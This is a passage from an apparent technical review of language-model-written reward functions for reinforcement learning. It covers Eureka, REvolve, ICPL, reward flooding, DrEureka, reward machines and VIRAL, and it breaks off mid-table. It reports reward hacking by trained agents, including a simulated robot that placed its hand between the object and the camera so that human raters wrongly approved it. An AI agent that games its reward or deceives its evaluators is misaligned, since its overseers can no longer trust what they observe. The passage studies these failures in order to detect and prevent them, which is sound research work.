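A user who can program may already have a reward function that partly works, which Eureka can use in place of the first round's output and then improve. Ma and colleagues tried this on several of the two-handed tasks, choosing some where the human-written reward was better than Eureka's and some where it was worse. On all of them, the search that started from the human-written reward beat both that reward and the ordinary Eureka search.

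Even poor rewards written by people helped. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. This is plausible, since a designer can see by common sense that a hand must get close to a bottle, but needs experience with training to choose how steeply the reward should rise as the hand approaches.

Starting from human-written code doesn't guarantee that the final reward will reflect the user's intentions, because the search still uses the fitness score to choose which revisions to keep. If the score measures only whether a bottle opens, the search may drop the user's penalty for gripping too hard. A user who cares about the penalty should also include it in the fitness score or check the final code.

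### Turning comparisons into a score

Many people find it easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer than to explain what is wrong with either. Conventional preference learning trains a neural network to reproduce such choices and then uses it as the reward, like the earlier method for comparing single images but with trajectories in place of images. If the network gives a reward r̂ to each step, the probability that a person will prefer trajectory 1 to trajectory 0 is assumed to be

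P(1 beats 0) = exp(Σₜ r̂(s¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) / [exp(Σₜ r̂(s⁰ₜ, a⁰ₜ)) + exp(Σₜ r̂(s¹ₜ, a¹ₜ))]

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people comparing two trajectories will choose the one with the higher total reward 73 per cent of the time if the difference is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if it is 3.

The network starts with no knowledge of the task, so it needs a lot of choices. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, cite a figure of more than 10,000 comparisons for a task as simple as pressing a button. (This is not the Yu who led *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*.)

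Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, used people's comparisons without training such a network. Their system keeps a population of reward functions, divided into 13 groups, and has GPT-4 Turbo produce new ones from the old. In each generation:

1. The system picks existing functions, favouring those with high ratings. The language model either changes one term of a function or combines the best terms of two.
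2. A policy trains on each of 16 new functions.
3. People watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs improvement.
4. The choices update each policy's rating. A new function joins its group if its rating is at least the group's average.
5. The ticked boxes become sentences in the prompt when the language model next revises that function.

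The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If policies A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, A's expected score against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (f − E_A), where E_A is A's expected score and f is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Every policy starts at 1500. A policy rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.64 against one rated 1500, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and drops about 20 if it loses. The formula for E_A has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but it uses a single rating for each policy instead of a sum of rewards.

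Unlike Eureka, REvolve keeps more than the single best function, so a function with one good term can remain long enough for later functions to reuse that term. REvolve takes a lot of human effort, with ten people each judging 20 pairs per generation, or 1,400 judgements over the planned seven generations.

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving through a simulated neighbourhood, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand. They also ran Eureka with the same kind of human feedback, and ran both systems with automatic feedback and a hand-designed fitness score. A new group of people then compared the best policy from each version. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings.

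| Version | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback moderately improved both systems on every task. REvolve's gains of 46 to 72 Elo points suggest that people would prefer the version with human feedback in roughly 57 to 60 per cent of comparisons, ignoring ties. For Eureka, the range is 61 to 67 per cent. These percentages are rough because Elo ratings also depend on the number and order of comparisons, and because Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds.

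The versions with human feedback also did better on the hand-designed fitness score, which is more surprising because only the automatic versions had used that score to select their rewards. Hazra and colleagues think the automatic feedback for running and door-opening was too sparse to guide revision well. People supplied both the ratings and the ticked boxes, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

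Raters scored REvolve's driving almost as highly as the expert human's, but they saw only short clips. Hazra and colleagues also trained new agents on the same reward in a neighbourhood with several moving cars. These agents lasted 135 steps out of 1,000 on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agent's vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars, so the reward may not be the cause. Agents trained on Eureka's reward lasted only 99 steps on average, and those trained on the expert-written reward only 71.

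### Choosing the best and worst video

In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) requires much less human feedback. Suppose the instruction is to make a humanoid jump like a real human. The language model receives this instruction and the environment's code, and writes six reward functions, replacing any that don't run. The system trains a policy on each function and makes a video of it. A person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst.

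The next prompt contains the code behind both choices, labelled as a good and a bad example, and the values of each reward term during training. It also contains the training values of the winners from earlier rounds and a second model's description of how the winning code changed between rounds. The prompt includes instructions to build on the good example and avoid using the bad one's code. The model then writes six new functions. After five rounds, the person picks a favourite from the five winners.

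Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons. In each round, finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds take 45, and choosing among the five winners takes another four.

In the first tests of ICPL, a program stood in for people by picking the videos with the highest and lowest task scores. These tests compared ICPL with three conventional methods, PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, which received between 49 and 15,000 simulated choices. In later tests, seven volunteers gave the feedback, five on existing benchmark tasks and two on the jumping task. The table shows the five benchmark tasks that the volunteers worked on. Higher scores are better, and the conventional columns give the best of the three methods.

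| Task | Conventional, 49 choices | Conventional, 15,000 choices | Generated code, no feedback | ICPL, simulated person | ICPL, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.901 | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

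Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30. On these tasks and two others, ICPL with 49 simulated choices beat every conventional method, even when those methods had 1,500 or 15,000. (On two very easy tasks, every method got the top score.) But the column for generated code without feedback shows the best of 150 reward functions that the model wrote, 30 in each of five experiments, and on all five tasks this already beat the conventional methods with 15,000 choices. Most of ICPL's advantage therefore comes from using a language model that can read the environment's code. The conventional methods didn't use one, so the factor of 30 is a poor measure of how much ICPL learns from each choice.

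Comparing ICPL with the unguided code gives a better idea of what the choices add. The average gain is about 27 per cent with a simulated person and 18 per cent with real people. Without the quadcopter, these averages fall to 21 per cent and 9 per cent. The quadcopter's score is minus its distance to a target, so moving from 0.041 away to 0.018 counts as a gain of 55 per cent, although the standard deviation between runs was about 0.3. With real people, the humanoid and the Allegro Hand improved by only about 1 per cent each.

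All of these scores are the best of five experiments, which favours methods with variable results. The simulated person is ideal, because it judges by exactly the score used in the final test. The test is also somewhat unfair to the real people, because their result is the score of the video they picked, whereas the best unguided function is selected by task score.

The 49 choices also take a lot of computing and waiting, because each video comes from a separately trained policy. An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), reports 16.4 hours of training for the humanoid, about the same as PEBBLE with 1,500 choices, while PrefPPO took 2.2 hours. With a real person, an experiment lasted two to three days because the volunteer had to wait several hours between rounds.

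### A more human jump

Jumping like a human is a better test of whether people's choices matter, because nobody had a score for it. Many generated rewards led to what Yu and colleagues call a "leg-lift jump", in which the humanoid raises one leg and pushes off with the other. The humanoid leaves the ground, so this jump would pass a simple height test.

In the first round of this longer trial, a volunteer passed over a leg-lift jump and chose a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs but didn't get off the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off. Choosing by height would probably have ruled out that first attempt, but the volunteer could see that it was the better starting point.

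Twenty other people then compared the result with a jump from unguided code, and 17 preferred ICPL's. The comparison was fairly demanding, because the unguided jump was a volunteer's favourite of 180 candidates, from five experiments with six rounds of six candidates each. As in the Eureka study, though, people voted on two particular videos. The vote is strong evidence that people preferred this jump, but weaker evidence that another volunteer using ICPL would get one as good.

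### Where the user's meaning gets lost

The model still has to turn a user's comment into reward terms and weights. Suppose a user watches the lander and writes "too aggressive". They might mean the speed of the descent, the tilt in the turns or the repeated bursts from the engines. The model could raise the weight on speed, but this would only indirectly reduce the bursts, and the lander's state doesn't record which engine is firing. The model also has to choose how much to change a weight. Too small a change will have no effect on the behaviour, while one that is too large could give hovering a higher reward than landing. REvolve's tick boxes make comments easier to interpret, but they limit the user to complaints that the researchers anticipated.

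A choice between videos contains even less information, because it doesn't include a reason. In the jumping trial, the code for the first three rounds has the same four terms: upward movement, sideways movement, the forces on the feet and the angles of the leg joints. The revisions mostly changed how sharply each term responds. No term rewards using both legs together, although the volunteer seems to have been selecting for that. The leg joint term is largest when the average angle is zero, although a comment in the code describes it as encouraging movement away from the neutral position. The volunteer's preference affected which function was kept but wasn't written into the code, so training again on the final code might not produce the same kind of jump. Yu and colleagues propose letting people explain their choices in future versions.

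People also can't see errors in the code that have little effect on the video. The earlier version of *ICPL* prints the five functions that one volunteer chose for a running humanoid. Each subtracts three "penalties", for force, unnatural poses and large actions, of the form

penalty = exp(−x/τ)

where x is the amount of force, for example, and τ is a constant. This is largest when x is zero, so the code penalises gentle movement more than violent movement, much like the reversed rotation penalty in Eureka's code. With weights of only 0.01 to 0.02, the terms probably made little difference to the running. The language model changed their constants and weights from round to round, and a comment in the third function says that it was trying to make them effective, but it never corrected the sign.

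Even the main goal of a task can be hard to judge from video. In the first round of the same trial, the volunteer estimated each robot's speed from how quickly it left the picture. The robots ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer picked one that scored 4.52 over one that scored 5.94. The selected robot's score still rose to 6.98 by the fifth round, so an occasional mistake of this size needn't ruin a search. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a four-legged robot follows changing speed commands, because people couldn't tell from the video whether it was following them.

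When several people give feedback, they may want different things. If half of REvolve's evaluators like fast driving and half like cautious driving, both styles will get middling ratings, and the language model will receive contradictory advice from the ticked boxes. ICPL avoids this by relying on one person per search, but the result then reflects that person's taste. The 20 people who judged the jump were between 23 and 28 years old, and 17 were graduate students, so their agreement may not extend to a wider group.

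An agent can also appear to succeed only because of the camera's position. In a 2017 post about its work with DeepMind on learning from human preferences, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips approved, and the learned reward reproduced their mistake. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A second camera or a reading of the contact forces would also have shown that the robot wasn't grasping the object.

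Reward code is probably less vulnerable to this failure. In conventional preference learning, the network learns to reward whatever people approve of, so training pushes the agent directly towards behaviour that fools them. In ICPL and REvolve, the agent trains on code that measures quantities in the simulator, such as the distance from hand to object. A false grasp would first have to arise from a flaw in that code or from incomplete training, and people would then have to choose it. If they chose it, the next prompt would include the code behind it as a good example.

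## Errors in generated reward code and ways to catch them

A video can show that an agent misbehaves without showing which line of code is responsible. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat this as a debugging problem. They read reward functions that a language model had written, sorted the faults into types, and tested whether describing those types to the model helps it avoid them. (This is not the Wang who led *RL-VLM-F*.)

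Most of their tests use MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds that includes DoorKey. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the reward functions from a text description. It saw no images, so the results concern how well a model writes reward code, not how well it reads pictures or video.

### Small bonuses that outweigh the goal

Reward flooding occurs when bonuses at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function for an 8×8 version of DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting this bonus and reached the goal in about 5 per cent of runs.

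To see how a small bonus can do this, suppose a function gives 0.05 for every step on which the agent carries the key and 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. Counted from pickup, reaching the goal after n steps is worth

0.05 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99ⁿ = 5 − 4 × 0.99ⁿ

Finishing after 30 steps is therefore worth about 2.04. Holding the key for 180 steps without finishing is worth 5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰), or about 4.18. The value of finishing rises with n, so the agent always gains by waiting. If the run lasts 180 steps, the best plan is to carry the key and step onto the goal at the last moment, which is worth about 4.34.

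A bonus of b at every step forever is worth b/(1 − γ), which is 100b here. Any bonus above 0.01 can therefore outweigh a goal worth 1, and the 0.02 bonus for walking forward was worth up to twice as much as the goal. The discount factor γ is a setting of the learning algorithm, so a model given only the task and the environment can't do this calculation.

Giving the bonus only once, at pickup, removes the gain from waiting. The code then has to record that the agent has already received the bonus, or the agent could drop the key and pick it up again to get another. Wang and colleagues provide a dictionary for this that keeps its contents until the run ends.

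A one-time bonus can still change which route is best. Suppose the door is already open, so the agent doesn't need the key. Walking straight to the goal in 10 steps is worth 0.90. With a bonus of 0.2 for the key, picking it up at step 5 and reaching the goal at step 20 is worth 1.01, so the agent makes a pointless detour.

Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, also avoids the detour. If the potential is 1 while the agent carries the key and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the run, then picking up the key adds 0.99 to the reward, each further step with it subtracts 0.01, and the end of the run subtracts 1. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, leaving only the reward for the goal.

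| Reward for the key | Finish 30 steps after pickup | Hold the key for 180 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 at every step | 2.04 | 4.18 |
| 0.2 once, at pickup | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Potential of 1 while carrying it | 0.74 | 0 |

### Misread interfaces and weak shaping

Generated code can also misinterpret the simulator's numbers. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but some functions mixed up the action numbers. Others tried to read information that the documentation doesn't mention.

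Many of these errors seem to come from incomplete documentation. When Wang and colleagues described every action and every available field in full, all the first and final functions passed an automatic check for unknown fields and invalid action numbers. The check doesn't test whether the code uses a valid number for the right purpose, so a function meant to reward walking could reward turning and still pass.

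Giving a reward function more information doesn't always help. On KeyCorridor, a harder task with three subgoals, the simulator can supply short descriptions of events, such as a door opening. Agents succeeded in 55.2 per cent of episodes when the reward function could use these descriptions and 86.8 per cent when it couldn't. Wang and colleagues suspect that the descriptions led the model to write overly specific code. The result is tentative because each version had only five runs, and the runs differed widely.

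*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes other misreadings that produce no error message, such as treating a partial view as the whole scene or a time limit as the natural end of a task. MiniGrid shows the agent only a seven-by-seven area in front of it, so code that looks for the goal in this view would fail to find it when the agent turns away.

Wang and colleagues also found bonuses that were too small to guide the agent, though these were rarer. This error is hard to diagnose because a weak bonus and a failure of the learning algorithm both lead to low reward and low success. According to the review, language models are better at judging whether a quantity should rise or fall than at choosing how much to reward it.

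### What refinement gained

Wang and colleagues' full method first tests the initial reward function for 500 episodes, or runs. The model receives its code, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, then rewrites the function. This can happen up to three times. A new agent then trains for 3,000 episodes on the final version. The table gives average success rates over ten runs. In LavaGap, the agent must avoid lava on its way to the goal, and in FourRooms, it must find its way through several rooms.

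| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |

The generated functions helped most where the agent could learn very little without them. On the other three tasks, one-shot code did worse than no shaping, and refinement at best brought results back to about the level reached without shaping. It therefore makes sense to try the sparse reward first, since shaping can make an easy task harder.

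The averages for one-shot code hide large differences between functions. If J(f) is the performance of an agent trained on function f, its variance has two parts:

Var[J] = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

Results vary partly because the model writes different functions and partly because of luck in training. To separate these effects on the larger DoorKey task, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated functions, using the same five random seeds for each. They attribute 96 per cent of the variance to the choice of function, with a 95 per cent interval from 66 to 100. If an agent fails at this task, the code is therefore the probable cause, and training again on the same function would rarely help.

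This doesn't hold everywhere. The estimate for KeyCorridor was 50 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 90. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it was 7 per cent, and training for longer helped more than rewriting the reward.

### How much of the gain comes from diagnosis

Refinement uses more training than a single attempt, but extra training doesn't explain the gain on DoorKey. Agents trained without shaping for the same total number of episodes still succeeded only 4.7 per cent of the time.

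The prompts are a more serious problem for the comparison. The refinement prompt includes a fixed list of common mistakes, with advice such as "Do NOT add per-step bonuses", which the one-shot prompt in the main experiment lacks. To see how much this list matters, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback:

| Feedback to the model | DoorKey, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
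| The same, plus the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about the current function | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list accounts for most of the gain. The warnings may add to it, but the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance.

One published DoorKey run fits this reading. Its first reward function included a bonus of 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. In the next version, the model removed the bonus and added a reward for progress across the grid, and the fixed list recommends both changes. Success in the trials rose from 29 to 67 and then 78 per cent, and the final agent reached 99. By the published thresholds, none of the automatic warnings should have appeared at any stage. The flooding warning, for example, requires a success rate below 20 per cent.

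In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the one-shot and refined versions the same full interface description and advice, and started each pair from the same function and random seed. The p-values in the last column are corrected for six comparisons, since making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck.

| Model and task | One-shot | Refined | Corrected p |
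|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | 1.00 |
| Opus 5, DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | 1.00 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant, but in some rows the test had little chance of finding an effect. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten pairs and left the other six tied. The test calculates how often random signs would produce a difference at least this large, and with four untied pairs the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴, or 0.125. Multiplied by six, this gives the 0.75 in the table, so even improving every untied pair couldn't have produced a significant result. The table does show that a good first prompt leaves much less for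 refinement to fix, but it doesn't show that refinement is useless.

A user shouldn't expect a new attempt with Haiku on KeyCorridor to match the earlier figure of 86.7 per cent. With a more complete prompt, refinement reached only 46.5 per cent, and a separate rerun of the original method reached 55.2 per cent.

Search without diagnosis also did well. In one version, Haiku wrote two functions, the system tried both, and Haiku revised the better one twice using only the success rate and average reward. This used the same number of model calls and training episodes as the full method. It reached 98.4 per cent on DoorKey, compared with 94.6 per cent for diagnosis, and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, compared with 46.5 per cent. These differences could also be due to chance, but they give no reason to prefer diagnosis to a small search.

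### Testing the code before training

The simplest protection is to run the code before training with it, as VIRAL does. Wang and colleagues run it on dummy inputs in a sandbox, a closed environment that allows only basic operations. During the matched test, 29 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's revisions failed. In 14 of them, the system couldn't find a complete function. Another 11 tried to import forbidden modules, and the other four returned the wrong kind of result or used an undefined name.

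The function that rewarded walking in circles would have passed this check, because it ran without error.

A more informative test changes one relevant fact and checks that the reward moves in the right direction. For instance, comparing slow and fast rotation would have exposed the reversed penalty in Eureka's published code. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* recommends such tests, including cases where the object moves in or out of the target area while the background stays the same. Venuto and colleagues' verifier also tests what a function rewards, by running its code on expert and random trajectories.

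Tests on single states can't reveal flooding, because each bonus looks harmless on its own. A programmer can find it by comparing the total discounted reward of two imagined runs, one that finishes promptly and one that waits. This takes a few lines of code and doesn't require training the agent, but the programmer has to realize that the agent might wait.

### Comparing reward with success

A short training run can reveal behaviour that nobody expected. Wang and colleagues warn the model of possible flooding when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 per cent. An agent that walks in circles and almost never reaches the goal fits this pattern.

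The warning misses an agent that exploits the bonus but still reaches the goal. In the earlier calculation, the best policy carries the key until the last moment and then steps onto the goal. Its success rate could be 100 per cent, even though the reward function gives more reward for wasting nearly the whole run. A limit on the average time to finish would catch this case.

The reward-hacking warning can also be wrong, and acting on it can make a good reward function worse. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the average reward was about 2,000. The system warned of reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule that triggered the warning with one based on whether the reward rises or falls during the trial. This stopped the false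 warnings but didn't produce a clear improvement over one-shot code.

On KeyCorridor, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when the researchers removed the flooding warning, and they suspect that the warning gave false alarms there too. The evidence for this is weak, because the test used only three runs per version and chance alone can produce much larger changes. In the same test, removing a different warning, which could never have appeared in trials of this length, lowered success from 71 to 18 per cent.

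### Waiting until the agent is competent enough

Judging reward functions by an early trial can also rule out a good one. If a robot arm can't yet reach a cabinet handle, a reward for pulling the handle gives it almost nothing to learn from, even if that reward would work best later. A reward for approaching the handle will look better at first, but may then keep the arm hovering near the handle without pulling it.

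Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, compare candidate rewards at several points during training instead. At each checkpoint, their system, RHyVE, makes a copy of the agent for each candidate, including the state of its learning algorithm. It trains each copy briefly on its candidate and then scores them all on the same measure of success:

J_t(h) = Eval(Train(z_t, h, L))

Here z_t is the agent at checkpoint t, h is a candidate reward and L is the length of the extra training. All the copies start with the same abilities, so a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the rewards.

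RHyVE accepts a comparison only if the same candidate reward wins at least 75 per cent of repeated trials and its lead is reliably above a small threshold. If one candidate wins throughout, the system uses it for all of training. If an early winner gives way to a stable later one, the system switches from the first to the second. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch. A bonus for carrying a key could be useful early on, while the agent is learning to fetch the key, provided that the later reward drops the bonus.

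The main test was a robot arm opening a cabinet, with three candidate rewards. At the earliest checkpoint, no comparison met the standard. At the second, the same candidate won at the two longer trial lengths. At the third, one candidate won in trials of 50 and 100 updates and another won in trials of 400, and both results met the standard. At the last checkpoint, no trial length met the standard. A more competent agent therefore doesn't guarantee a clear result, and a winner that looks reliable may be the best candidate for only a short part of training.

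Wu and colleagues then compared training on the later reward from the start with training briefly on an early reward before switching to the later one. The scores are averages over eight runs.

| Method | Best success score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the checks | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up, then the later reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |

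The warm-up gave a higher best score in five of the eight runs, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.305). Extra training closes most of the gap in the best score but none of the gap in the final score, so the better evidence for switching is that the agent kept more of what it had learned. The same warm-up raised the best score from 0.145 to 0.207 with one set of rewards written by a language model and from 0.211 to 0.639 with another.

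RHyVE can avoid choosing a reward function too early, but it can only choose among the candidates it has. On a cube-stacking task, every method failed, so the comparisons provided no useful ranking. RHyVE also evaluates all candidates with the same measure of success, so if that measure counts a half-open cabinet as a success, RHyVE will too.

### Asking for safety in the prompt

Some faults in reward code become serious only when a policy runs on a real robot. A simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring rewards will tend to select ones without safety terms. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to real robots and addressed this problem by adding a safety instruction to the prompt, telling the model to consider terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the task.

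The researchers could have added a penalty for motor force to the finished reward instead. But a person would have to define the penalty, and if it were too large, the robot might learn to barely move. When the model's instructions cover safety from the start, it can balance the penalty against the other terms as it writes them.

DrEureka also varies the simulator's physics, such as friction and the robot's mass, so that the policy can cope with differences between simulation and reality. It first finds the range of each setting in which an initial policy still works, and GPT-4 then chooses narrower ranges for training. Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a real four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second:

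| Reward and physics settings | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Original Eureka, fixed physics | 0 m/s |
| DrEureka's reward, fixed physics | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka's reward, varied physics | 1.66 m/s on average |
| Human-designed reward and physics | 1.32 m/s |

The first two rows both use fixed physics, which suggests that the reward determined whether the robot walked. However, each row appears to report results for only one chosen reward function. Functions generated from the same prompt can differ so much that another search with the original Eureka might have found one that worked.

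The safety instruction also doesn't change how the search selects a reward function. The search can still select one in which the model gave the penalty for motor force too little weight to matter, unless the fitness score also limits motor force.

A reward that works well with one set of physics settings can lead to dangerous behaviour with another. Ma and colleagues kept DrEureka's reward but had GPT-4 choose the ranges for the physics settings without first finding out where the initial policy worked. Of the 16 resulting policies, 15 moved in a jerky and dangerous way on the real robot, often triggering the cut-off that protects its motors. The researchers tried all 16 on the robot because they couldn't reliably tell from the simulation which would do well.

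### Limiting what the model can write

A restricted format can rule out some errors. For example, the model can write only a potential Φ, from which fixed code computes the shaping reward. If that code sets the potential to 0 at the end of every run, the agent can't gain by going back and forth or by waiting, however badly the model chooses Φ. But someone still has to supply a correct reward for finishing, and a user who asks for a gentle landing may not have one.

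A reward machine, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them, restricts the order of events instead. For DoorKey, the stages could be fetching the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. A labelling function checks each state of the simulator for events, such as the agent picking up the key, and an event moves the machine to the next stage. If the agent receives rewards only for these moves, and the machine never returns to an earlier stage, the agent can earn each reward only once per run.

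A reward machine loses that protection against flooding if it also gives a reward at every step within a stage, which the general definition allows. If dropping the key returns the machine to its first stage, the agent can also collect the pickup reward repeatedly, unless the penalty for dropping the key is at least as large.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write reward machines from a text description and an image of the environment. One model writes the stages, the labelling functions and a sentence describing each subtask. A critic then suggests improvements over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct the result. During training, the agent also receives a numerical encoding of the sentence for its current subtask, which identifies the stage it has reached.

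This worked on three hard MiniGrid tasks where standard methods learned nothing. One of them, BlockedUnlockPickup, requires the agent to move a ball, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. In Wang and colleagues' tests, no method completed this task in more than 1 per cent of episodes, even with a hand-written reward. The restricted format may not be the main reason for the difference, because the two studies used different learning algorithms and only the agents trained with reward machines received information about their current subtask. In another experiment by Creus Castanver and colleagues, agents learning many tasks did best when they received both the machine's rewards and the description of the current subtask.

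Creus Castanver and colleagues state that a well-designed machine preserves the best policy for the original sparse reward. But a machine that always rewards fetching the key can still cause the pointless detour when the door is open. They used another language model to judge the machines that various open models had written for 1,000 tasks. Larger models wrote correct machines more often, but a judge that reads the code may make the same mistake about the task as the model that wrote it.

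The labelling functions are also ordinary code, so a misread interface can still cause errors in them. In Venuto and colleagues' DoorKey test, a faulty check counted the key as collected whenever the agent was near it. A labelling function with the same fault would advance the machine too early. But a labelling function is short and has a single purpose, so a person can test it by placing the agent beside the key and checking whether the machine advances.

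## Whether the learned behaviour matches what the user meant

Suppose a user asks for a lander that will "land gently between the poles", and the trained craft drops hard onto the pad. It passes a test that checks only for a safe landing between the poles, but it hasn't followed the instruction. Another craft hovers for most of the run and then touches down softly. It has followed the instruction, but a user who assumed it would save fuel wouldn't want it.

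A study of generated rewards can therefore answer three different questions:

| Question | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent succeed? | A success function from the benchmark or the user | Anything the function doesn't check |
| Did it follow the instruction? | Ratings of videos by people or a model | Faults that don't show on video |
| Was it what the user wanted? | The user's own verdict | Faults the user hasn't noticed yet |

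Most of the results so far measure task success. Reward Design Agent's alignment scores measure how well the behaviour matches the instruction. In the user studies of Eureka, REvolve and ICPL, outside raters chose the behaviour they preferred. This comes closer to measuring what a user wants, although the raters hadn't set the goals themselves. VIRAL's evaluation covers both task success and how well the behaviour matches the instruction, and the two sets of results are very different.

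### VIRAL's success rates

Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues measured success in three environments. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced. Averaged over ten runs, agents trained on VIRAL's reward had a success rate of 0.853, compared with 0.587 for agents trained on Gymnasium's standard reward. With VIRAL's reward, the pole leaned slightly less (0.0625 against 0.0646) and the cart moved slightly more (0.308 against 0.281). VIRAL wrote its reward functions from a text prompt, without refinement.

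The goal in the prompt was to keep the pole upright for as long as possible. Gymnasium's standard reward already fits this goal well, since it gives 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. VIRAL's function probably helped agents learn faster, and the learning curves in an earlier version of the paper support this. With longer training, agents using the standard reward might have done as well.

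On the simulated motorway, VIRAL's reward beat the standard one in 7 of 10 runs, with a median success rate of 0.78. This is weak evidence that VIRAL's reward is better, because if the two were equally good, VIRAL's would win at least 7 of 10 runs about 17 per cent of the time. It is also unclear which model wrote the functions. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues name Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the paper, but in the earlier version they credited the same seven wins and the same median to a model with 7 billion parameters.

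The VIRAL paper compares the system's reward functions for Lunar Lander before and after one round of feedback from a video-language model. Each version had ten runs, with 100 test landings after each run, and a safe landing between the poles counted as a success. The revised functions were 18.33 per cent better on average, but the paper doesn't give the two success rates or say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If the starting rate were 0.60, a relative gain would raise it to 0.71, and a gain in percentage points would raise it to 0.78.

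The revised functions also had the benefit of a second attempt. Isolating the effect of the video would require the coder to rewrite some functions without the video description.

### VIRAL's human ratings

To find out whether agents followed their instructions, Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues collected ratings of 120 videos from 25 annotators. The videos came from Lunar Lander, the motorway and two simulated robots, Hopper and Swimmer. Each environment had ten videos for text prompts, ten for image prompts and ten for prompts with both. The annotators gave 1,777 ratings, about 15 per video. For each video, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 ("Strongly disagree") to 5 ("Strongly agree").

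The mean rating for the first statement, "I understand the instructions", was 4.89. About 8 per cent of the ratings were below 5, so confusing prompts can't explain much of what follows.

The paper reports a mean of 2.14 ± 1.42 across environments for "The instructions are followed". That figure follows a statement, in the same sentence, that image prompts did worse than text prompts, so it is unclear whether the mean covers only image prompts or all three kinds. If it covers all three, the typical agent didn't follow its instructions. Otherwise, the figure supports that conclusion only for image prompts, and the text gives no average for the others.

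The ratings vary widely. If 1.42 is their standard deviation, about half could have been 1 and about a fifth 4 or 5. Some agents probably did what the prompt asked, though most didn't.

The paper also has a table with much higher ratings:

| Environment | Image | Text | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
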